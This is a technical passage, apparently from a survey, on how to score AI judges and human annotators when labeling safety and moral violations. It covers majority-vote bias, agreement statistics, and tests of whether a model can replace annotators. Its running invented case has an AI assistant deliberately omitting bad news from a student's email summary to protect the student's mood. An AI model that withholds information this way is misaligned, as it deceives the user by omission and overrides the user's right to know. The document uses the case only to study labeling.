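Suppose 70% of people call each of a set of acts wrong. A labeler that always answers "wrong" agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. A typical person agrees with another only 58% of the time, because the probability that both call the act wrong is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the probability that both call it acceptable is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The constant labeler therefore scores 12 points higher than a typical person, even though it ignores the content of the acts. Its advantage comes from low variance, because it never gives the less common answer, while people do so 30% of the time.

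Scoring against a majority vote widens the gap between the constant labeler and a person. A majority of three people calls the act wrong 78.4% of the time, so the constant labeler's score rises to 78.4%, but the score of a person outside the panel rises only to 61.4%. These scores don't show whether a vote is the right reference when people disagree about right and wrong.

In the same example, the constant labeler's rater equivalence depends on how the human labels are combined. With majority voting, the equivalence is infinite, because no panel, however large, quite reaches 70% agreement with a further person. With a combiner that knows the base rate, it is zero, because the combiner can predict "wrong" every time without asking anyone.

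The constant labeler loses its advantage when the majority condemns some acts but not others. If 70% of people condemn half the acts and 30% condemn the other half, always answering "wrong" matches a randomly chosen person's answer 50% of the time, while the typical person matches 58% of the time. To reach 70%, a labeler must know which way most people lean on each act. That shows knowledge of public opinion, but it doesn't show that the labeler judges an act better than a person who disagrees with the majority.

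In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) study this kind of knowledge directly. For each of 120 online comments, at least 50 members of a group, such as women in the United States, had said whether they found it toxic. Models then estimated the percentage of the group that would find each comment toxic. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

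That target is easy to meet. If 70% of a group finds a comment toxic, one person's yes or no estimates that share as either 100% or 0%, with an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging three people's answers reduces this to 0.07, and averaging five reduces it to 0.042. The typical error is therefore still about 26 percentage points with three people and 20 with five. A model that gives a steady estimate can be wrong by 20 points on such a comment and still match five people.

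Amin and colleagues express the trade-off in a formula close to Spearman–Brown. If k estimates each have bias μ and variance V, and their remaining errors correlate at γ, the squared error of their average is

μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k.

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. When people are asked for their own views, their answers have little bias as a sample of the group but high variance, so a good estimate requires many of them. A model's answers have low variance, so asking the same model again adds little. The model can therefore beat a small number of people despite its bias, but it loses when enough people are included.

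For a more even comparison, the researchers also asked people to estimate what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic. A single model estimate had a lower error than a single person's for every gender group, partly because people's estimates tended to be too low. But models' errors grew when the target group was more specific or less common. People did better than most models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's reactions differed. Turning on a model's reasoning mode often made its estimates worse, apparently because it began applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting people's answers. Amin and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to moral judgments, where opinion is more contested.

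### When a person helps write the answer key

The other mistake flatters people. Researchers often score an annotator against the majority vote of a panel of three that includes that annotator.

In the running example, a panel member disagrees with the majority only when both other members give the opposite label. This happens when the member is right and both others are wrong (0.75 × 0.25² = 4.7%) or when the member is wrong and both others are right (0.25 × 0.75² = 14.1%). Each member therefore agrees with the majority on 81% of items.

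The model has no vote, so it agrees with the majority only when both are right (0.80 × 0.844 = 67.5%) or both are wrong (0.20 × 0.156 = 3.1%), about 71% of the time in total. The person, though less accurate, appears to lead by ten points. To match the person's score, the model would need a true accuracy of about 95%, well above the panel's. With a panel of five, the distortion is smaller, but the person still leads by 78% to 74%.

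Even a person who labels by tossing a coin can beat the model this way if the other two people on the panel are each right 75% of the time. When those two disagree, the coin-tosser's label decides the majority and so always matches it. Overall, the coin-tosser matches the majority on 69% of items, while the model matches it on 65%.

Leaving the person's own labels out of the reference restores the true order, with the model ahead. If the other two people provide the reference, with ties broken by coin toss, the person scores 62.5% and the model 65.0%. Against a separate panel of three, they score 67.2% and 70.6%. In both cases the measured gap is smaller than the true five points because the reference labels contain errors, so detecting it takes more items than with a perfect answer key.

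The person and the model must also be scored against the same reference, as Resnick and colleagues stress. In the running example, a model with 70% accuracy would agree with the majority vote of three people on 63.8% of items, while two people would agree with each other on 62.5%. The model would therefore appear to beat people who are five percentage points more accurate.

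## What is a correct label when people disagree about right and wrong?

In the worked examples so far, every item has a correct label, which a typical person finds 75% of the time. On ethical questions, people can read the same item carefully and still disagree. When they do, it is unclear what a labeler must match to count as accurate.

In an invented case, a student asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email on the evening before an exam. One message says that the student's scholarship application has failed. The assistant leaves it out, recording in its log that it did so to spare the student a bad night. Of ten annotators who label the summary, six call it a violation and four call it acceptable.

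### Six standards for one case

At least six standards could determine the correct label:

| Standard | Correct label here | What accuracy measures | Does adding people help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | Probably "violation" | Matching what most people think | Yes, if they represent the population |
| Any single objection | "Violation" | Finding acts that someone objects to | No, larger panels just flag more |
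| Expert verdict | Depends on the expert | Matching the expert | Only if most people lean the expert's way |
| Written policy | Depends on the wording | Applying the text | Yes for slips, no for gaps in the text |
| Distribution of opinion | About 60% object | Estimating that share | Yes |
| Moral truth | Unknown | Being right | Only under conditions like Condorcet's |

A majority label from ten people can't reliably show what most people think about a divided case. If the population were split evenly, six or more of the ten would call the summary a violation 38% of the time. If 60% of the population considers it a violation, a majority of an 11-person panel will agree 75% of the time, and a majority of a 101-person panel about 98% of the time.

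Flagging an act whenever a single annotator objects makes sense when missing a harm is much worse than raising a false alarm. But the label then depends on how many people the researchers hire. If 5% of people object to some act, a panel of three flags it 14% of the time, a panel of ten 40%, and a panel of 100 more than 99%.

If an expert on student welfare decides that one night's delay does no harm and clears the assistant, the four annotators in the minority are correct. As with Condorcet's voters, a larger panel becomes more likely to reach the expert's verdict only if people agree with the expert more than half the time. Experts also disagree with each other, and *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) points out that they may do so even when applying criminal law.

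If an assistant misleads someone by omission without saying anything false, it complies with a policy that forbids only false statements but violates one that forbids misleading by omission, so the correct label depends on the policy. Adding annotators helps to cancel out careless readings of the policy, but it can't settle a case that the policy doesn't cover.

When the target is the distribution of opinion, the correct label is a percentage. An estimate from a sample of ten people is typically off by about 15 percentage points, and one from 100 people by about five. The majority label applies a 50% cutoff to this percentage, but a safety team could choose a lower one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) treats the cutoff as a policy decision, since the labels alone can't determine it.

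Finally, there may be a moral truth that most people miss. If each annotator independently finds it 75% of the time, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the majority in a 6–4 vote has a 90% chance of being right. That chance falls to 60% if each annotator finds the truth 55% of the time, and to 31% if each finds it 40% of the time. Nobody can tell which figure applies without already knowing some of the moral answers.

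### Applying a rule or giving one's own view

The question annotators are asked limits which standard of correctness their labels can support. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *descriptive* annotation, in which people report their own view, from *prescriptive* annotation, in which they apply a written standard whether or not they agree with it. Descriptive labels can be used to estimate how opinion is distributed, but they are poor evidence that an act breaks a policy.

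Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and its members agreed 73.9% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.20. Another group applied detailed guidelines and agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group was asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech but was given only a short definition. Its members agreed no more often than those giving personal views, at 72.5% with a kappa of 0.15.

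Annotators given a brief instruction such as "flag harmful responses" may therefore record their personal opinions, even if the team later treats the labels as policy decisions. The high agreement in the second group shows that people can apply detailed guidelines consistently, but the guidelines themselves could still be wrong.

Even a long policy leaves room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. The researchers checked the disputes and attributed most to different readings of the text rather than to oversight. One dispute, similar to the scholarship case, was over whether deliberately giving a user only part of the information breaks the requirement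 to be factual.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) observes that when a policy can be interpreted in more than one way, a model judge must choose one interpretation. A team that uses a single judge then gets a definite label for every item and may never learn that the policy was unclear, whereas a panel's split vote would have revealed it.

Judging whether a rule was broken also differs from judging whether the facts named in the rule are present. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues wrote four simple codes, such as a dress code and a policy for online comments. For each code, they showed 2,000 images or texts to two groups, with 20 people from each group judging each item. One group saw the code and decided whether the item violated it. The other group never saw the code and only marked which of three features were present, such as a short skirt.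 The researchers counted any marked feature as a violation.

People who judged the rule directly found fewer violations than people who answered factual questions. The average gap was under eight percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for school meals and pets. Part of the gap could arise because any one of three features counted as a violation, so mistakes on each would add up. But people who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so this can't explain the whole gap. Telling people the purpose of the factual questions did not remove the difference.

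Many safety rubrics work like the factual questions. They list checks, and failing any one of them counts as a violation. In the scholarship case, nine of the ten annotators might agree that the assistant left out something important, but only six say that it did wrong. A judge that scores the checklist would then look accurate when compared with the labels for omission and too strict when compared with the labels for wrongdoing.

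### What a split vote can mean

The right response to a 6–4 vote depends on why the annotators disagreed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) names three possible causes: annotators misunderstand the task, the policy is ambiguous, or people hold different values. Better training can fix misunderstandings and clearer wording can reduce ambiguity, but when values differ, someone has to decide whose judgment should count.

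They looked for these causes in 350 conversations between people and chatbots. For each conversation, 123 annotators had judged whether the chatbot's reply was safe, and safety experts had supplied a reference label. Some annotators marked harmless replies as unsafe because the user had said something harmful. These votes were mistakes, because the annotators were labeling the whole conversation instead of the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. The experts labeled these replies as safe, but the policy was unclear about whether changing the subject was good enough.

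Disagreement caused by ambiguous wording is often hard to separate from disagreement about values. If a team rewrites its policy to say that an assistant may delay bad news by a few hours, it removes the ambiguity but also sides with the minority in a moral dispute.

People can disagree about a label even when they focus on the same evidence. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined about 20,000 social media posts, each labeled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers also highlighted the words that justified their choice. Among posts that split workers only between "hate speech" and "offensive", 58% of the pairs who disagreed had substantial overlap in their highlighting, meaning that more than half of the words highlighted by either worker were highlighted by both. This suggests that many workers noticed the same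 insult but disagreed about whether it amounted to hate speech. With only three labels per post, however, the researchers could not rule out that some of the dissenting votes were errors.

A standard classifier trained on the majority labels matched those labels on 80% of the posts where workers had agreed and 58% of the posts where they had not. The second figure partly reflects the instability of the labels, because no labeler can reliably match a majority verdict that would change with a new panel. If the population splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, two separate panels of three would reach the same majority verdict only 54% of the time.

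### Scoring against one person at a time

To choose how to score a labeler, Resnick and colleagues propose asking whether each item has an objective answer and whether an error is equally bad on clear and borderline items. They call the second property *equanimity*.

If there is no objective answer, some researchers define a labeler's usefulness as its expected agreement with a randomly chosen person. Scoring the labeler against one person's label per item estimates this agreement without bias. If several people have labeled the items, they recommend scoring the labeler against each person separately and averaging the scores, which makes the estimate more precise.

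This method accounts for how divided people are. In the scholarship case, a judge scores 0.6 points for answering "violation" and 0.4 for answering "no violation", a difference of only 0.2. For an act that nine people in ten condemn, the difference is 0.8. When the majority vote is the reference, the less popular answer scores a full point lower in both cases.

Two judges can swap ranks depending on whether the correct label is the majority vote or one person's answer. Suppose a test has 100 acts, and 95% of people condemn each of the first 40 while 55% condemn each of the other 60. Judge A flags only the first 40, and Judge B flags only the other 60. Judge B matches the majority vote of a very large panel on 60% of the acts and Judge A on 40%, although Judge B has cleared 40 acts that almost everyone condemns. When the labels are compared with one randomly chosen person's answers instead,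 Judge A agrees 65% of the time on average and Judge B 35%.

Resnick and colleagues recommend the same method when an objective answer exists but errors on clear items are worse. A hospital may face greater liability for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that 60% would have caught. A platform may believe its policy has a right answer for every post and still care most about the obvious violations. A "no" to either question therefore leads to scoring against one person at a time, so the method fits most cases.

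This reasoning can fail in safety work for a reason the two questions don't capture. Some violations are borderline because they are hard to see. A deception that 60% of annotators notice may do more damage than a crude one that 95% notice, since its target may miss it too. Scoring against one person at a time gives the subtle deception less weight, although a safety team might want to give it more. Before adopting the method, the team needs to know whether people disagree about what happened or about whether it was wrong.

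### When there is a right answer that nobody has

If there is an objective answer and all errors are equally bad, the labeler should be scored against that answer. Radiologists can often wait for a biopsy, and a safety team can sometimes check whether an agent deleted a file. When no such check exists, Resnick and colleagues prove that no fixed panel size guarantees the same score that the true answers would give.

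To illustrate the problem, they consider a labeler that is right on 99% of items. Half the items are violations, and people correctly label 80% of the violations and 70% of the acceptable items. The labeler agrees with a single person only 74% of the time. It agrees with the majority vote of five people 88% of the time, and in most of the remaining cases the majority is wrong.

Correcting for this requires knowing whether the model and the human annotators make mistakes on the same items. Suppose the human labels are right 90% of the time and the model agrees with them 90% of the time. The model could be right on every item, if all the disagreements are human mistakes, or on only 80%, if it repeats every human mistake and adds as many of its own.

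Using a larger panel of annotators doesn't always rank labelers more accurately. In one constructed example, two labelers have true accuracies of 74% and 64%. Scoring them against one person preserves that order, 61.5% to 61.4%, but scoring them against the majority vote of three people reverses it, 63.1% to 63.3%. The example shows that a reversal is possible, not that it is common, and no realistic test could detect gaps that small.

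Resnick and colleagues consider this situation uncommon because it requires an objective answer, equal harm from every error and no access to the truth. But a team that believes in moral truth and counts every missed violation equally meets all three conditions, and no choice of panel will give it a guaranteed score.

### Items with more than one defensible label

So far, each annotator has had to choose one answer. Guerdan and colleagues study *rating indeterminacy*, where more than one rating of an item is defensible. They compare forced choice with *response sets*, in which an annotator marks every answer that seems reasonable.

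Suppose three of the six annotators who called the summary a violation, and three of the four who called it acceptable, would have marked both answers if allowed. "Violation" is then reasonable to nine people and "no violation" to seven. The forced vote is still 6–4, as it would be if all ten were certain. Many patterns of opinion can produce the same forced vote.

This can make a good judge look bad. A judge that also considers both answers reasonable, but says "no violation" when it has to choose, contradicts the majority label even though its full view of the case matches that of six annotators. Another judge could match the majority label because it breaks ties in the same direction, while having a very different view of which answers are defensible.

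Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving eight commercial models 11 rating tasks, on qualities such as toxicity and factual consistency, with each question in both formats. The models differed widely in how they resolved doubt. In a task on the fluency of summaries, when a model chose the negative rating under forced choice, the chance that it would also accept the positive one as reasonable ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

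These differences affected which judge looked best. On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one measure of agreement with people, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. However, the datasets contained no response sets from people, so the researchers had to assume a range of possible ones. Few of the tasks involved moral questions, and the size of the effect on ethical labels is unknown.

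Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option where possible. Otherwise, a team can collect response sets and compare the judge's with people's. In their experiments, collecting both a forced-choice answer and a response set for 100 items worked almost as well for selecting judges as having response sets for every item.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Two labelers can also agree on a verdict but disagree about why it is right. *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, in which leading models matched the majority label on about 88% of 500 scenarios, also tests for this. In three of the five areas of ethics it covers, the people and the models also had to choose their reasons from a fixed list.

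In one scenario, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. In questions about duties and excuses generally, people chose "irrelevant" most often, in 37.9% of their answers, whereas the leading models chose "morally wrong" in 57.0% of theirs. The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than people did.

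The people did not agree closely on reasons either. On a scale from 0 (no shared principles) to 1 (identical choices), the average overlap in reasons for the duty questions was 0.265 between two annotators and 0.235 between an annotator and a model. People therefore differed from models only slightly more than they differed from each other. But the leading models' reasons overlapped with each other by 0.478, so replacing several people with several models would narrow the range of reasons. For both people and models, the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdicts.

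Two judges' reasons can matter even when their labels match, because the judges may disagree on a new kind of item. For new items of the same kind as the validated ones, matching labels are enough, since a safety score uses only the labels. Suppose two judges both flag the scholarship summary, one because the student may need the time to find other money and the other because the summary misleads. If the student had asked the assistant to hold back bad news until after the exam, the summary would no longer mislead, but the student could still lose time, so the judges would give different verdicts.

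If two judges each apply their own reason perfectly, they agree exactly when their reasons lead to the same verdict. That might happen in 95% of the cases in a validation sample, but in only 60% in a new setting where users often give instructions that bring the reasons into conflict. We could infer very little about the new setting from the 95%, because the sample contained so few cases where the reasons conflict.

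*Agreement Is Not Alignment* does not test whether its models diverge from people on new kinds of cases. Oesterling and colleagues describe a way to test this without relying on stated reasons. They fitted a simple, readable model to each labeler's verdicts, used it to identify the features that seemed to make a text unsafe, and had GPT-4o edit the text to remove them. If the labeler's verdict changed as predicted, those features had probably mattered.

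They ran this test on five language models. The simple models predicted the labelers' verdicts on most of the edited texts, though some edits only added a disclaimer and left the dangerous content in place. A team could test the scholarship summary the same way by adding the student's request to hold back bad news, changing nothing else, and checking whether the judge and the six annotators who objected still give the same verdict.

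## Which tests show that a model can stand in for an annotator?

After a team chooses a standard for its labels, it still has to decide whether a particular model can apply that standard in a person's place. Most teams start by measuring agreement because it requires no answer key, but without one, agreement can't show who is right.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 transcripts and each flags ten as violations. They have five of these in common, so they disagree on ten transcripts and agree on 90. If each had flagged ten at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, both flagging about one (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%) and both leaving about 81 unflagged (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%).

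Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, so the annotators achieved 44% of the possible improvement over chance. If each had flagged 50 transcripts and they had still disagreed on ten, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. The same number of disagreements therefore gives a lower kappa when violations are rare.

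Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

To find the expected disagreement, researchers pool all the labels and calculate how often two labels drawn at random would differ. In the example, 20 of the 200 labels are "violation", so two random labels would differ 18.1% of the time. The observed disagreement is 10%, so alpha is 0.45.

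Kappa and alpha are almost the same here because both annotators flag equally often. If one flagged many more transcripts than the other, alpha would be lower than kappa, because kappa bases chance agreement on each person's own rate of flagging. Alpha also works with more than two annotators, missing labels and ordered scales, where confusing "mild" with "severe" can count as a larger disagreement than confusing "mild" with "moderate".

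Neither measure shows whether the labels are correct. If half the transcripts are violations, two annotators who each label 90% correctly with independent errors have a kappa of 0.64. Two who label only 60% correctly but make exactly the same mistakes have a kappa of 1.

### A reliability coefficient that barely depends on the judge

Psychologists have other statistics for measuring a test's reliability, and some researchers now apply them to model judges. Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that these statistics are easy to misread.

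Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer might contain. Zhu had decided which claims to include, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each claim was present, and 180 of its responses were usable. It was wrong on 4.72% of the verdicts, nearly always because it accepted a missing claim.

Zhu calculated the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which is high when answers that satisfy one checklist item tend to satisfy the others. The coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free ones, so its mediocre value is not a measure of the judge's reliability.

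The Spearman–Brown formula explains the value. The correct verdicts on pairs of checklist items correlated at 0.098 on average, and ten items with that correlation give a reliability of 10 × 0.098 / (1 + 9 × 0.098) = 0.52. This figure depends on how Zhu constructed the answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient rose from 0.01 when all the answers were of similar quality to 0.68 when their quality varied widely.

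The near-match is partly a coincidence. If the judge had made the same number of errors independently, the coefficient would have averaged 0.47. Its errors tended to fall on the same questions and answers, which raised it to 0.52. A judge can therefore look more reliable because its errors fall on the same items.

The judge even beat a perfect scorer on another statistic, the dependability index, which is meant for tests with a pass mark. With a pass mark of four claims out of ten, the index was 0.741 for the judge's verdicts and 0.676 for error-free verdicts, although the judge made the wrong pass-or-fail decision on 3.9% of answers.

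These were science answers, but the same problem could affect a safety rubric with ten yes-or-no checks. An equally accurate judge would get a high coefficient on transcripts that ranged from very good to very bad and a low one on borderline cases. Zhu recommends reporting the coefficient beside its value for correct labels, along with the judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection. Calculating that value and those rates requires a sample with known answers.

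### Judges that change their verdicts

A judge's consistency with itself is easier to check. A judge should give the same verdict to two versions of a reply that mean the same thing. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested six judges this way. They had GPT-4o Mini answer 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, then translated each request and reply into five languages. They also had the model rewrite each reply in ten ways, for example more formally or with its verdict at the end.

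The table shows how consistently each judge answered whether the reply was safe:

| Judge | Same verdict across languages | Alpha across languages | Same verdict across rewrites | Alpha across rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 | 77.9% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | undefined | 98.9% | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 | 84.8% | 0.65 |
| Command A | 98.7% | 0.09 | 98.4% | 0.08 |
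| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 0.51 | 97.5% | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 0.29 | 98.2% | 0.63 |

Command A rarely changed its verdict between versions of the same reply, but its alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is low. Its figures suggest that it called fewer than 1% of the versions unsafe, and that when it did, it would have given another version of the same reply that label only about a tenth of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict much more often, but it also called most replies unsafe, which left far more room for its verdicts to differ. Alpha is undefined for GPT-4o Mini across languages because the model gave every version the same verdict.

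Most judges had a higher alpha across languages on a second set of 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, where the harm was more obvious. In one inconsistency from the advice set, Gemini labelled the Hindi version of a reply unsafe because it lacked a warning, but labelled the English original safe although it had no warning either.

Some of these changes may be justified. Two of the ten rewrites deliberately made the reply's endorsement stronger or weaker, and a more cautious reply can be safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also relied on machine translations that people did not check thoroughly.

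If two versions of a text mean the same thing and a judge gives them opposite verdicts, exactly one verdict is wrong, so inconsistency gives a minimum error rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts on 20% of translated pairs, so at least 10% of its verdicts were wrong if the translations preserved the meaning. Inconsistency doesn't give a maximum error rate, because a judge that never changes its verdict could be wrong every time.

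### The alternative annotator test

Agreement figures, such as a kappa of 0.5 between a model and people, also don't show whether the model is good enough to use. The alternative annotator test from Calderon and colleagues gives a yes-or-no answer.

The researchers first leave out one annotator, then score both that person and the model against the remaining annotators. The score on each item is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label. The researchers then count how often the model scores at least as high as the person, and how often the person scores at least as high as the model, so a tie counts for both.

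In the running example, three people are each right on 75% of items and the model on 80%. When one person is left out and scored against the other two, the model scores higher than that person on 12.2% of items, the person scores higher on 9.7%, and they tie on 78.1%. Ties are common because the model and the person often give the same label, and because both score one half whenever the other two people disagree. Counting ties, the model scores at least as high as the person on 90.3% of items, and the person scores at least as high as the model on 87.8%.

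In the second step, Calderon and colleagues subtract a cost allowance from the person's figure, because model labels are much cheaper and a team might accept slightly worse ones. They suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs most. With an allowance of 0.1, the person's figure falls to 77.8%, and the model leads by 12.5 points.

A paired t-test then checks whether chance could explain a lead that large. With 100 items, a typical p-value in this example would be about 0.004, which is strong evidence for the model. Without the allowance, the lead would be only 2.5 points and the p-value about 0.3. Detecting this real but small lead would take more than 900 items.

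The researchers repeat this for every person, and each comparison gives the model another chance to win by luck. The third step corrects for this with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of wins that are false. With three people, the model wins all three comparisons if every p-value is below 0.027. Otherwise, it wins two if the two smallest are below 0.018. Failing that, it wins one if the smallest is below 0.009.

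Finally, the model passes if it wins against at least half the people, which means two out of three here.

### How much the allowance forgives

The allowance has a large effect on which models pass. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With an allowance above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 nearly all failed. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that a researcher can justify, so a reader needs to know both the value and the reason for it.

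The allowance is also more generous than it looks, because it doesn't translate directly into accuracy. In the example with three people, the person's lead over the model before the allowance is

(2p − 1)(p − m),

where p is each person's accuracy and m is the model's. The factor 2p − 1 appears because the other two people can agree on the wrong label, which then rewards whoever is wrong. When p is 75%, that factor halves the difference in accuracy. With an allowance of 0.1 and enough items, any model above 55% would pass. With an allowance of 0.2, so would a coin toss.

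Calderon and colleagues anticipate this problem. They recommend an allowance below 0.1 when people agree poorly, as they do in this example, where kappa between people is only 0.25. They also warn that a researcher could deliberately choose weak annotators to help a model pass, and ask researchers to report how well the people agreed.

Skewed labels can distort the result too. In a dataset of article summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. The small model Mistral gave similarly high scores and passed on this criterion, while other models gave the top score only about 30% of the time. Across the whole dataset, Mistral did best on average in the comparison with people, even though its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.12. The same distortion could easily occur in safety work, where violations are often rare. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving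 the rarer labels more weight.

A model may also pass on one criterion and fail on another. In a dataset about chatbots' emotional support for queer young people, all six models passed on sensitivity, but all six failed on four of the other nine criteria. A safety team should therefore test each criterion in its rubric separately.

Even a perfect result doesn't show that a model's labels are correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model does at least as well as every person on every item if it always gives the majority label. A model that gets a perfect result this way also repeats the majority's mistakes.

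### The AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test needs people who have each labeled a substantial number of the same items. Crowd workers often label only a few items, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that needs just three labels or more per item, from any annotators.

The AltRA-Test compares an all-human panel with one that includes the model, and repeats the comparison 300 times. Each time, it draws a random sample of items, in which items can repeat, and picks three human labels for each. It calculates alpha for these labels, then replaces one label on each item with the model's and calculates alpha again. The repeated draws show how much the difference in alpha varies by chance.

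Omar and colleagues allow the mixed panel's disagreement, defined as 1 − alpha, to be at most 10% greater than the human panel's. If the human panel's alpha is 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's disagreement can be at most 0.44 and its alpha must be at least 0.56. The model passes if the mixed panel stays within this 10% limit in at least about 95% of the rounds.

In the running example, where half the items are violations, the three people have an alpha of 0.25. The model, at 80% accuracy, has an alpha of 0.30 with each person, slightly higher than the people have with each other. The mixed panel's alpha is the average over its three pairs, (0.25 + 0.30 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.28. The margin is 0.075, so the mixed panel's alpha could fall as low as 0.175 and the model would still qualify.

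The next table applies the same calculation to other levels of human accuracy. It gives the accuracy that a model must exceed to pass each test, assuming three people, independent errors and enough items to remove the effect of chance:

| Each person's accuracy | Allowance in the alternative annotator test | Model accuracy needed there | Model accuracy needed in the AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|---|
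| 75% | 0.10 | 55% | 64% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 71% | 87% |
| 95% | 0.20 | 73% | 93% |

The AltRA-Test is much stricter when the human annotators are accurate, because its margin shrinks as they agree more with each other. In the alternative annotator test, the suggested allowance grows with the annotators' expertise.

The AltRA-Test's margin makes the test too easy to pass when people hardly agree. Omar and colleagues simulated a model that gave random labels. It never passed when the human annotators' alpha was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

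In the main simulations, which used four labels and 200 items, models that were more accurate than the people passed 98% of the time, and less accurate models passed about 1% of the time. With two labels, such as "violation" and "no violation", the more accurate models passed 82% of the time. A safety team with a two-label task would therefore need more than the 100 or so items that are often enough for other tasks.

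### How often models pass

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models couldn't handle every kind of material, which left 201 model-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, which told the model to reason before answering, models passed in 71 pairs (35%). With the prompting method that worked best for each model, they passed in 95 (47%).

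The second figure is somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of up to five methods after seeing the results gives a model several chances to pass by luck. The best single method took a majority vote over three prompts and passed in 83 pairs.

Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed at assigning star ratings to restaurant reviews, and none passed at rating the severity of hate speech or the persuasiveness of arguments. Five of the 20 datasets had a human alpha below the recommended 0.2, so passing the test on those datasets means little.

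One dataset had an answer key, which made it possible to check the test itself. The task was to name the object in a photograph, and people were right 94% of the time on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test can identify accurate labelers, at least when people are mostly right and the answer isn't a matter of opinion.

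### Moral verdicts and conversational safety

Scruples is one of two datasets that are closer to the labels used in safety work. It contains real-life anecdotes, each with 30 moral verdicts from members of an online community, who chose among five labels. Human panels had an alpha of 0.38 and the margin was 0.062, so a mixed panel needed at least 0.32. With the default prompt, mixed panels that included one of the three Gemini models scored 0.43 to 0.45. Panels with one of the two GPT-5.6 models scored 0.39 and 0.35. Panels with one of the six smaller open models scored between 0.08 and 0.27, so all six fell short.

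In a panel of one model and two people, one of the three pairs contains only people, which dilutes the model's effect on alpha. If the model uses each label about as often as people do, a mixed-panel alpha of 0.45 means that the best Gemini model agreed with a typical person at about 0.49, compared with 0.38 between two people. The model is clearly better at predicting the community's verdicts, but this doesn't show better moral judgment, because predictable answers alone can raise agreement.

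DICES-350 is the set of chatbot conversations in which Oesterling and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement. Its 123 annotators had an alpha of only 0.20, the recommended minimum. Four of the 11 models passed when each used its best prompt: both GPT-5.6 models (Luna and Terra), Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model Gemma 3 12B.

Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within 13 demographic groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx annotators. GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

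These failures were narrow, and even a suitable model could easily fail at least one of 13 tests. If it had a 95% chance of passing each test and the results were independent, it would pass all 13 only 51% of the time. Three models failing in the same group is stronger evidence, but those results come from the same 22 people, so chance could have affected all three in the same way. Testing the whole pool can hide such differences, because larger groups contribute more of the labels. In simulations where a large group and a small group held different views, a model that followed the small group's view rarely passed, even when it made fewer errors than the people did.

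### Hiding in the crowd

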